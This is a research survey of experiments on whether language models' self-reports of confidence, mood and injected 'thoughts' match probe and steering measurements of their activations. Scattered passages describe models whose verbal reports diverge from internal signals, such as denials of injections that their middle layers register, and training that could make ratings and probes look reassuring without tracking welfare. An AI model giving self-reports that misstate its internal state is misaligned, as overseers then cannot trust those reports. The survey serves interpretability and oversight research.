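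Miao and Ungar then used a probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question and steered its stated confidence to match. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced Mistral 7B's calibration error from 35% to 3%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) instead trains the model to state the probe's score, so nobody needs to read its activations afterwards. Both methods help users who see only the model's words, but a rating that copies the probe adds no information for someone who already has the probe. The rating also misses errors that the probe misses. In the training study, neither the probe nor the trained model detected wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

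### How the question changes the rating

Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two. They had decided in advance that correlations of at least 0.6 would show that the three formats measured the same thing. The highest correlation was 0.25, between the labels and the choice. The correlation between the number and the choice was −0.07.

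That last figure conflicts with Kumaran's main result because stated confidence barely predicted the model's decision. These models were much smaller than Kumaran's, and 87% of their confidence ratings were 90 or higher, which is close to boilerplate. Even after stating 90 or more, they abstained 27% of the time. Kumaran's numerical ratings also predicted abstention no better than chance for both Gemma models on MMLU-Pro.

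Numerical confidence ratings seem especially prone to this problem. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of models' ratings on the usual scale, and a scale from 0 to 20 worked better. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, 27% when it could abstain, and 14% when it answered in words.

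Smaller changes in wording may matter less, at least for stronger models. *Look It Up* (2025) found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the scores GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave under two phrasings, though both phrasings asked for a score between 0 and 1. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that ratings were fairly stable when the request for confidence changed, but less stable than when other parts of the prompt changed.

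*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that studies that change the prompt usually also change the answer. A different rating may therefore belong to a different answer. Kumaran avoided this by fixing the answer first and asking about it separately. Miao and Ungar's results give another reason to request the answer and the rating separately. When their models only rated their confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the models had to give a rating and then solve the problem in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with higher confidence tended to be associated with lower accuracy.

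## Ratings of inner states compared with probes

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence against whether its answer was correct. They have no correct answer for a model's rating of its own happiness, so they compare the rating with the output of a probe for happiness. If the rating tracks the probe's output, users who can't record the model's activations could use the rating instead.

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) asked Llama 3.2 3B to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity during 40 conversations. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with probe scores from just before each question. A larger follow-up by Martorell and Bianchi, *Don't Ask*, found instead that asking for a rating changes the probe score, and that the rating hardly reflects what the score was beforehand.

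### Eight models and four states

The follow-up tested three Llama models, four Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Sixty topics were everyday, such as sourdough baking. Martorell and Bianchi wrote the other forty, such as another rejected job application or a workday in a noisy cafe, to bring out a particular state.

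After every turn, they copied the conversation so far and added a question asking the model to rate how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9. They asked about interest, focus and impulsivity in separate copies. The original conversation continued without these questions, so a rating couldn't influence later turns.

They did not use the digit that the model would have written. Instead, they took the model's probability for each digit and calculated the average:

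rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

If a model gives 4 a probability of 20%, 5 a probability of 50% and 6 a probability of 30%, its average rating is 5.1. If the probabilities change to 10%, 50% and 40%, the average rises to 5.3, although the most likely digit is still 5. This matters because the most likely digit often varied so little that it was close to boilerplate. Its entropy was only 0.53 to 1.06 bits, depending on the concept, out of a possible 3.32. The average also correlated more strongly with the wellbeing probe (0.44, compared with 0.35 for the most likely digit). The average gives the self-report a better chance of adding information, but it is partly a measured signal, since it relies on token probabilities that a chatbot user normally can't see.

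To build the happiness probe, Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer about twenty neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, under two sets of instructions, one describing the model as profoundly happy and the other as profoundly sad. The probe is the difference between the average activations in the two cases, scaled so that a few highly variable activations don't dominate. They built the other three probes the same way, contrasting interested with bored, focused with distracted, and impulsive with planning.

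They then tested whether the probes detect the intended states. They steered a model in both directions along a probe and had another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, pick the reply that sounded happier (or more interested, and so on). It picked correctly in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and concept. They also told the models at some point in a conversation to respond, for example, "in the happiest way possible", then removed the instruction from the text and read the probe on the reply. Probe scores were higher than under the opposite instruction for all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was statistically significant for 31.

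### Before the question and after it

Martorell and Bianchi read each probe at several points. The reading *before the question* is the average over the model's last ordinary reply. The reading *after the question* comes from the token where the model begins its answer to the rating question. The *no-question* reading comes from the token where the model begins its next ordinary reply in the original conversation. The last two readings both come from the start of a reply, so comparing them shows what the rating question changed.

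The table shows how closely the ratings followed each reading, averaged over the eight models. Each figure is the change in the rating, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in the probe score. The figures exclude the average trend over the conversation.

| State | Before the question | After the question | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
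| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Before the question, the association was positive and significant in 13 of the 32 combinations, and in those 13 the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the rating. After the question, the association was positive and significant in 19 combinations, and the average in those was 13.6%. Both averages are inflated because they include only the significant combinations. Across all 32, the averages were 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after.

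The ratings matched the probes less well on trends over the conversation. From the first turn to the tenth, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the wellbeing probe fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Interest and focus showed the same pattern, and the rating and the probe both rose only for impulsivity. Someone who relied on the ratings would conclude that the models were becoming happier and more interested, although the probes indicated the opposite.

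The rating question also changed the probe readings, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with no question. Asking how long or how formal the last reply was had about the same effect. Probe scores also varied less across conversations after the rating question, typically only a fifth as much as without it.

Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking a model about its state disturbs that state. But every question in the experiment told the model to reply with only a number, and they built the probes from replies in prose. The probe score may therefore change because the model is about to write a single digit, whether or not its mood has changed. Asking for a number that involves no rating, such as the number of days in a week, would help test this, as would asking how happy the model is without requiring a number. Without such tests, the 3.1 standard deviations show that readings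 before and after the question aren't interchangeable, but they don't show that the question upset or calmed the model.

The closer match after the question doesn't show that the model reported a state it was already in. The probe reading and the rating come from the same step of computation, so the probe may partly be detecting the rating the model is about to give. The happiness rating also had almost no association with the happiness probe when the probe was read after the question about length (0.07, compared with 0.33 after the question about happiness).

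The question asks about "right now", but the earlier reading covers the previous reply. Correcting this mismatch by asking how happy the model had felt while writing that reply barely helped. It raised the association with the earlier reading by at most 0.05, and no concept got above 0.11. Stated confidence seems to work differently. Kumaran and colleagues found signs that a model computes it as it finishes the answer and retrieves it later.

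It isn't clear why the two papers disagree so much. In the follow-up, the association between Llama 3.2 3B's ratings and the earlier reading was at most 0.06 for every concept. The follow-up removes the average trend over turns, which can inflate a plain correlation. Even without this adjustment, only 7 of the 32 associations were significantly positive, and 11 were significantly negative. The follow-up deserves more weight because it has more models, more conversations and better controls, but a result that can reverse like this needs replication by other researchers.

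### Why steering can still change the rating

Steering mostly changed the ratings as it would if the ratings depended on the probed states. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models throughout the conversation and the question, the rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. Going from negative to positive steering changed the rating by an average of 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for each of the other states.

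A rating can respond to steering like this and still be useless for measuring the model's state before the rating question. Suppose a model's happiness is 2 in one conversation and 8 in another, and the question moves both to 5. The model then accurately reports 5 in both conversations. If researchers add 3 to its happiness throughout, both ratings rise to 8. The ratings depend on the model's state, but researchers can't use them to tell in which conversation it was happier before the question.

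Martorell and Bianchi applied steering to different parts of the text in Llama 3.2 3B to find out when it affected the rating. The table shows how many points the rating changed from negative to positive steering.

| State | Throughout | Only before the question | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
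| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering only before the question hardly changed three of the four ratings, although it moved the probe's reading on the last reply by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation. The model could have used those altered activations when it answered, because it can draw on every earlier token, but apparently it mostly didn't. The focus rating is a partial exception. This is the most informative experiment in the paper and would be worth repeating on a larger model.

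The steering effects were also not always specific to the probe directions. In the same model, steering along 7 of 20 random directions changed the wellbeing rating more than steering along the happiness probe did. For the other three states, steering along the probe changed the rating more than any of the 20 random directions did. In Llama 3.2 1B, only the happiness probe had a larger effect than all 20.

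The prompt can change what a model reports even when the intervention stays fixed. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the activations of three open models and asked them about affect-like states. Example answers from the wrong source shifted the reports towards those examples. Explicitly tying the question to the actual intervention reduced this effect.

### Ratings that match the wrong probe

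If a model's focus rating measures focus, it should match the focus probe better than the happiness probe. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with all four probes, using readings taken after the question, where the associations were strongest. A rating matched the probe for the same state best in only 9 of 32 cases, when 8 would be expected by chance. In Llama 3.2 3B, the focus rating's association was 0.67 with the happiness probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

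The sizes of the associations are slightly more favorable to the ratings. On average, a rating's association with its own probe was 0.08 weaker than its strongest association with the other three, compared with 0.15 weaker when the researchers shuffled which probe counted as its own. The ratings are therefore somewhat specific to the states they name, but not nearly enough for a reader to treat a focus rating as a measure of focus.

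The similarity between two probes' scores explained only about 11% of the variation in how strongly ratings matched other states' probes. The ratings are more alike than the probes are. For example, ratings of interest and focus had a correlation of 0.44, while the corresponding probes had a correlation of −0.02 before the question and 0.24 after it. Perhaps the models give high ratings to any state that sounds good in an assistant, such as happiness, interest or focus, but not to impulsivity.

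The ratings were also only weakly specific to the model. Martorell and Bianchi asked the models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user and "the assistant" seemed. A model's rating of itself should be much closer to its rating of the assistant than to its rating of the user. For wellbeing, the self-rating had an association of 0.39 with the rating of the assistant and 0.27 with the rating of the user. For focus, it was closer to the rating of the user. A self-rating may therefore reflect the mood of the whole conversation as much as anything about the model.

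Larger models were better at distinguishing themselves from the user, and their ratings of different states were less alike. But the association between their ratings and the probe before the question didn't increase with size in either the Llama or the Gemma family, and the ratings didn't become more specific to their own probes.

### Welfare assessments that use both

Anthropic has compared self-ratings with activations in much larger models while assessing whether its models might be faring badly. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report published with the model in June 2026, describes about 40 automated interviews on each of 41 questions about the model's circumstances. When a question raised a potentially negative aspect of its situation, the model rated its sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). The average rating was 4.51, slightly above neutral.

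Anthropic compared these ratings with readings from 57 emotion probes, taken at the start of the turn in which the model gave its rating. The strongest correlations were 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". These readings came after the request for a rating, like those Martorell and Bianchi found most favourable. A correlation of 0.40 corresponds to 16% of the variance in ranks, close to their 13.6%, though it is the strongest result from 57 probes. The interviews also covered different subjects, so a question about retiring the model could lower its rating and activate a sadness probe simply because the subject is sad.

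In another test, Anthropic took probe readings on prompts containing the interview questions, before the model had answered. Readings for sadness, fear, anger and urgency were lower than on prompts from distressed users, and those for joy and tranquility were higher. This agrees with the mildly positive ratings, but a comparison with distressed users gives them only weak support. These readings were also taken after the interview question, so neither test shows what state the model was in before anyone asked about its welfare.

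The wording of the question affected both the probe readings and the model's ratings. The probe readings became more positive when the prompt said the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The model's average rating shifted by 0.85 points when the interviewer led it towards negative answers instead of positive ones. The ratings of Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by only 0.13 points, so small differences between models' ratings are weak evidence that the models differ.

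Mythos 5 wrote in 99% of its responses that it couldn't verify whether its introspection had any access to its computations, so its verbal caution was close to boilerplate.

Anthropic also looked at the interviews where ratings and probes diverged most, and found no clear sign that the model was suppressing an internal state in what it said. It is cautious about this finding because it doesn't yet know how the probed emotions relate to self-reports. Anthropic had used both self-reports and emotion probes for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it again reports self-rated sentiment, but the welfare chapter has no section on emotion probes.

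Agreement between ratings and probes would be less reassuring if training had shaped both. *Opus 4.7 Part 3: Model Welfare*, a commentary on LessWrong, warns that a developer who relies on self-reports and emotion readings could end up optimizing those measures instead of welfare. Ratings and probes might then both suggest that the model is doing well even if it isn't.

### What a happiness probe measures

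Noisy probes partly explain the low associations in *Don't Ask*. Martorell and Bianchi read the same happiness probe at the first token of a reply and over the rest of that reply, and the two readings had a median correlation of only 0.45. Even a perfect self-report would therefore probably not have reached an association of 1 with the probe. Still, the association for happiness before the question was only 0.11.

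They also tested only one wording and one numerical scale, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Numbers may be an unusually poor format for these reports, as they often are for stated confidence. A model that rates its happiness at 5 in every conversation might describe differences if it could answer in words. However, some models give stock answers in words too. *The Geometry of “As an AI, I Don’t Have Feelings”* reports that models usually give the same denial of having feelings after good news and bad news, although their activations differ. That difference may only reflect the news itself, so it doesn't show that the denial is false.

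Another approach is to test whether a model represents its own statement as true. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, asked models whether they were conscious and applied classifiers that detect truth from activations. The models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This method could show whether a model is saying something it represents as false, but not whether the statement is correct, because a model may have learned to represent a false statement about itself as true.

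The happiness probe has a similar problem, because Martorell and Bianchi built and tested it on how happy replies sound. They accept that it may measure expressed emotion, and argue that a rating that doesn't even follow the tone of the last reply is a poor measure of that tone. This is a fair objection to replacing the probe with ratings. But a model helping someone after a job rejection should sound subdued, and if it then rates its happiness at 7, the probe can't show that the rating is wrong. To decide whether the probe or the rating is more informative, researchers would need a third measurement, such as whether the model changes the subject when it is free to.

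## Whether models can report changes to their own activations

When a happiness rating and a happiness probe disagree, nobody knows which one is wrong. Steering avoids this problem because researchers know what change they made to the activations and can check the model's report against it. They can also keep the conversation text the same with and without the change, so someone who sees only the prompt can do no better than guess whether there was a change.

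### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used steering for this purpose and called it *concept injection*. To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

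Reporting that a concept was injected is stronger evidence of detection than naming the concept. Steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to say "bread" in response to any question, but there is no obvious reason why steering would make the model say that it detects an injected thought. Lindsey therefore counted an answer as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly.

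Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the released models reported none in 100 trials. If half of all trials contain an injection and false positives never occur, a successful report makes an injection certain, but without one the chance of an injection is still 44%. The reader's average uncertainty falls only from 1 bit to 0.89. Outside the laboratory, if one conversation in a thousand contained an injection, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about fifty false reports for every correct one. The 100 trials are too few to rule out such a rate.

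In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before the forced word, Opus 4.1 more often claimed the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. The claim of intent is false, but the change in answers shows that the model's report depends on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

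Experiments like these could support three claims. One is that the report depends on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Another is that the report gives information that a reader of the same text would lack. The most ambitious is that the report rests on a representation of the state, meaning that the model represents the fact that it has a thought about bread and isn't merely being pushed towards certain words. Lindsey accepts that the experiments don't show this last claim directly.

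### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this bias in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. With a strong injection at the first layer, the model seemed to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy. The injection raised the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" by 3.19 for questions about injection, and by 3.22 for factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were nearly identical for all 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the model's apparent success came from a general shift toward "yes".

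The same model did much better when Hahami and colleagues asked which of ten sentences had received the injection. With injections at early layers, it chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also picked the more strongly altered of two sentences with up to 83% accuracy. A general push towards answering "yes" can't explain either result.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested detection and location with a single question. They either injected a concept at one of ten words or changed nothing, and the model had to answer with the word's label or "none". The table averages over six ways of labelling the words.

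| Model | Right word named after an injection | "None" when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a separate calibration. The labels also mattered a lot. When they were digits in shuffled order, Llama named an altered word in 87% of trials where nothing had changed. Still, all three models located injections far more often than chance, and the text was the same in every trial. This is good evidence that a report can depend on the model's activations and add information that isn't in the input.

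However, this information may be very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training checkpoints, a similar task with nine sentences. At its best setting, the model named the altered sentence 89.6% of the time, while a linear probe found it 99.1% of the time, so the model's answer could add almost nothing to the probe's. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance, so some trace of the location comes simply from how the network passes activations along. A model that reports this trace may be unable to report anything else about its computation.

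### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two much larger open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. With incoherent answers excluded, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, but Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama only 50.

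Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. The concept named in these answers is therefore close to boilerplate, even when the claim to have detected something is informative.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that when they stopped steering at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at middle and later layers. The right concept also tended to appear later in an answer than a wrong guess. With injections at one layer, it came about 43 words in, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses. It seems that the model first reports that something is unusual, and continued steering then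 sometimes pushes it towards the right word.

Their controls provide weaker evidence that models detect the injections. They asked the models whether a researcher had injected a thought into another model. At many layers, injected models answered "yes" to this question as often as to the question about themselves. At other layers, they answered "yes" more often about themselves, but even there Qwen gave some absurd answers. In 29% of trials at one setting, it said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported its own injections more often than it gave either of these answers. The difference between the self and other-model questions is evidence for detection, but it may look larger than it is because Lederman and Mahowald chose to focus on these layers for their low rate of "yes" answers about another model.

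### Signals that the answer leaves out

In these experiments, the injection continues while the model reads the question, so it might affect the answer directly. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only during an earlier exchange and removed the vector before asking about the injection. Any effect on the answer had to come from the stored activations for that exchange, which the model uses when it processes later tokens.

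When asked a plain question, the model had a 0.2% probability of answering "yes" without an injection and 0.3% with one, so its answer gave almost no information about whether an injection had occurred. After the researchers added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

They also used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, "yes" became very likely around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then much less likely in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald similarly found that when a model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. For a reader with access to the activations, the model's denial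 was therefore a worse source on whether an injection had occurred than the layers just before it.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also recovered some of the injected content. They gave the model a list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. Its choice, read near the end of the network, contained up to 1.66 bits about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. It chose "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time but never identified cats or bread. Choosing from a list is much easier than naming a concept freely, so this result need not conflict with the apples. Lederman and Mahowald also object that the injection may have made the concept's name more probable without the model recognizing anything.

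The effect of the prompt is hard to explain. When the question was vaguer, meaningless filler text worked better than the document about introspection. In Llama 3.3 70B, that document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also shifted the answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, they shifted these answers more than the answers about injection. Replications with other wordings would be useful before anyone relies on the 39.9% figure.

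In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, found another way to bring out the missing reports. Training chatbots to refuse some requests may also teach them to deny having thoughts, so the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B's activations. The model then detected 63.8% of injected concepts, up from 10.8%, and both detected and named 24.1%, up from 4.6%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Even with these false positives, if half of the trials contain an injection, the model's yes-or-no report removes about 0.28 bits of uncertainty about whether a concept was injected, up from 0.06.

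They also traced part of the computation. Certain features in the later layers, which the researchers call *gates*, promote the answer "no" when there is no injection. An injected vector activates many features in earlier layers, each of which responds to particular kinds of change, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Zou and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads, which move information between tokens. One group of heads affected whether the model reported a change, and another affected which position it named.

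This evidence is stronger than the success rates alone because it links the report to the injected state through steps that researchers can interrupt. Both groups also found that a single explanation such as "large changes trigger a yes" is too simple. Macar and colleagues found that for some pairs of concepts, a vector and its exact opposite both triggered detection. Zou and colleagues found that random vectors the same size as their concept vectors led to correct locations less often than expected by chance.

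Training seems to determine whether a model can use such information in a yes-or-no answer. Before any chat training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In tests on OLMo, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without appeared only with *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Yet Rubin and colleagues found that a base OLMo model could already locate an altered sentence. Perhaps the base model already has the information, and preference training mainly teaches it when to say no.

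### Prompts that pass for injections

In Lindsey's experiment, the model is in an unusual state exactly when someone has injected a concept. A model that could detect only that something was odd would do just as well as one that could detect changes to its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, distinguished these abilities by adding trials in which they changed only the prompt. In these trials, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

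Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B at first reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false positives on ordinary trials. But when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they often answered "injection" to the obsessive prompts. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered "nothing". Models that process images can make the reverse mistake. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model often reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture.

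The obsessive prompt doesn't rule out that reports of injections add information beyond the input, because a reader can see that prompt and allow for it. When the text is the same in both conditions, a "yes" that becomes more likely after an injection still gives the reader information that isn't in the text. Singh and colleagues accept this, but object to the idea that the model is monitoring its activations in particular. Confusing strange prompts with injections would still be a serious practical problem, because users write strange prompts far more often than anyone secretly injects a concept.

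Their other experiment is more damaging because it concerns states that arise naturally. Ji-An and colleagues had earlier sorted sentences into two groups by a model's own activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. They took its success as evidence that it could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same labels, using only the vectors for the individual words before the model had processed them in context. These classifiers did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues instead took the labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

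They found the same problem in Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' study of conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt claims, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict which of three groups its own internal "belief strength" fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%. The original success may therefore have depended on something as simple as how well known the names are.

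*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed such clues from a related test of whether models can *control* their activations. The model had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score, without knowing that the score came from a probe. If it could change its activations deliberately, the score should have risen even though the sentence stayed the same. Four models showed only small, inconsistent effects. Both studies suggest that earlier experiments on natural states succeeded largely because of the visible text, much as an outsider's guess can replace most of a model's explanation.

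### Training reports to follow the state

A model may fail to report a state only because nobody has trained it to do so. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could still detect it where the answer formed. But the model's reports hardly differed from those in matched controls, with the only excess being 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error.

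Training can also produce accurate reports that don't depend on the internal state they describe. Suppose a neuron is active mainly on city names. A model trained to report that neuron's activation could learn to give a high number whenever it sees a city, without using the neuron. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this *causal bypass* in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They tested for it by overwriting the neuron's activation while leaving the text unchanged. If a report depends on the neuron, it should follow the new value.

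After ordinary training, small models reported natural activations accurately, but their reports mostly did not reflect overwritten values. The exceptions were neurons in early layers at words close to the question. Tang and colleagues then overwrote activations during training too, and rewarded the model for reporting the new value. The reports then matched the neuron's actual value much better, with no loss of accuracy on natural activations. They also remained more accurate on unfamiliar text such as Bengali, where the clues learned from English are less useful. This shows that researchers can train a model to base its reports on a natural state rather than on clues in the text.

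The method did not transfer to neurons or layers left out of the training. Researchers therefore have to know which neuron they want a report on, and they can then read that neuron directly. For single neurons, Tang and colleagues took the "report" from a formula fitted to the model's last layer, not from the model's words, so the report is closer to a probe than to a chatbot's account of itself.

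Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied reports that a model had not been directly trained to give. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences. For example, Gregor Samsa might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much each character cared about each feature. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

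The question did not reveal the random preferences, so accurate reports went beyond the input. However, an outsider who had watched enough of the choices could also have worked out the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues compared which parts of the trained weights mattered for choosing and for reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 accurate models, compared with 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. This comparison could eventually help check reports that nobody can verify from behaviour. But the accurate models all started from a later checkpoint than the inaccurate ones, so some of the difference may reflect longer training rather than accurate reporting.

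### Representing the state as such

None of these experiments establishes that a model represents its internal state as its own. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. Its report would depend on the activations and add information that isn't in the text, but the program would not represent itself as having activations. Hahami and colleagues' comparison of two injections looks more sophisticated, but a program could also pass that test by comparing two sizes.

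The circuit that Macar and colleagues found combines evidence from a very large number of features, so it is much more complicated than a single threshold. But it could still be just an anomaly detector connected to the word "no". Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. The evidence so far doesn't favour either answer to the narrower question of whether models represent their states as their own.

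To make progress, researchers would need to find a task on which an anomaly detector and a model that represents its own state would behave differently, and then identify the mechanism responsible. Singh and colleagues' three-way choice is a start, but they note that a model could pass it by learning what an injection typically looks like.

Someone who only wants to know whether a model has been tampered with doesn't need to settle this question, because a "yes" can be useful evidence whatever produces it. The question matters more for the details that models add. In one of Lindsey's examples, Opus 4.1 described an injected thought as "overly intense" and said that it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could verify that a thought about text in capital letters had been injected, but couldn't check whether anything in the model corresponded to the reported intensity.

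## When an activation reading only repeats the input

Managers' judgement affects a company's figures as well as its prose. Suppose two retailers each sell $100 million of furniture on credit, at a cost of $90 million. One expects never to collect 2% of the money and reports a profit of $8 million. The other expects never to collect 5% and reports $5 million. If the second retailer's managers write that their year went as well as their rival's, they may be right, even though the reported profits seem to contradict them. Nobody will know which estimate was better until the customers pay or default.

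Readings of a model's activations also depend on the tool that produces them, and that tool may respond only to the text the model received. A happiness probe may just follow the tone of a reply, and simple classifiers given only individual words could match some models' reports on their own activations. A reading therefore needs to be tested like a self-report, by checking whether it adds anything to what an outsider could predict from the text.

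### Turning activations into words

A *verbalizer* is a language model that receives activations from another model, the *target*, and describes them in words. In Patchscopes, researchers copy the activations at one token of the target's input into a verbalizer while the verbalizer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, it needs no training. Latent Interpretation Tuning uses the activations at every token and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

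*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with a copy of the same model that received the input text and the question but no activations. (This is a different Li from the one who trained models to explain their own activations.) The questions asked for facts, such as a country's currency. The table shows the average share of correct answers over six kinds of question.

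| Model | Latent Interpretation Tuning | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

With Llama, the trained method did significantly better than the text-only model on two kinds of question, both about athletes. Even that advantage may come partly from the scoring, which counted only the first 20 tokens of an answer, because the text-only model tended to give longer answers.

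The comparison is relative, so equal scores don't show that the activations add nothing to the text. The choice of outcome is a bigger problem. Both copies of the model can name the currency of the United States, so a correct answer can't show that the verbalizer gained any information about the target.

Li and colleagues also trained a third model to rebuild the input from the target's activations. A model that answered the questions from this rebuilt text again averaged about 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the input and answering from it, which researchers call *text inversion*.

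To test whether the descriptions contain the target's knowledge or the verbalizer's, the researchers trained a target on biographies of fictional people. In one version, people's attributes matched stereotypes about their names, and the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the shuffled facts the target had learned. In a third version, with entirely invented attributes, neither method got any answers right.

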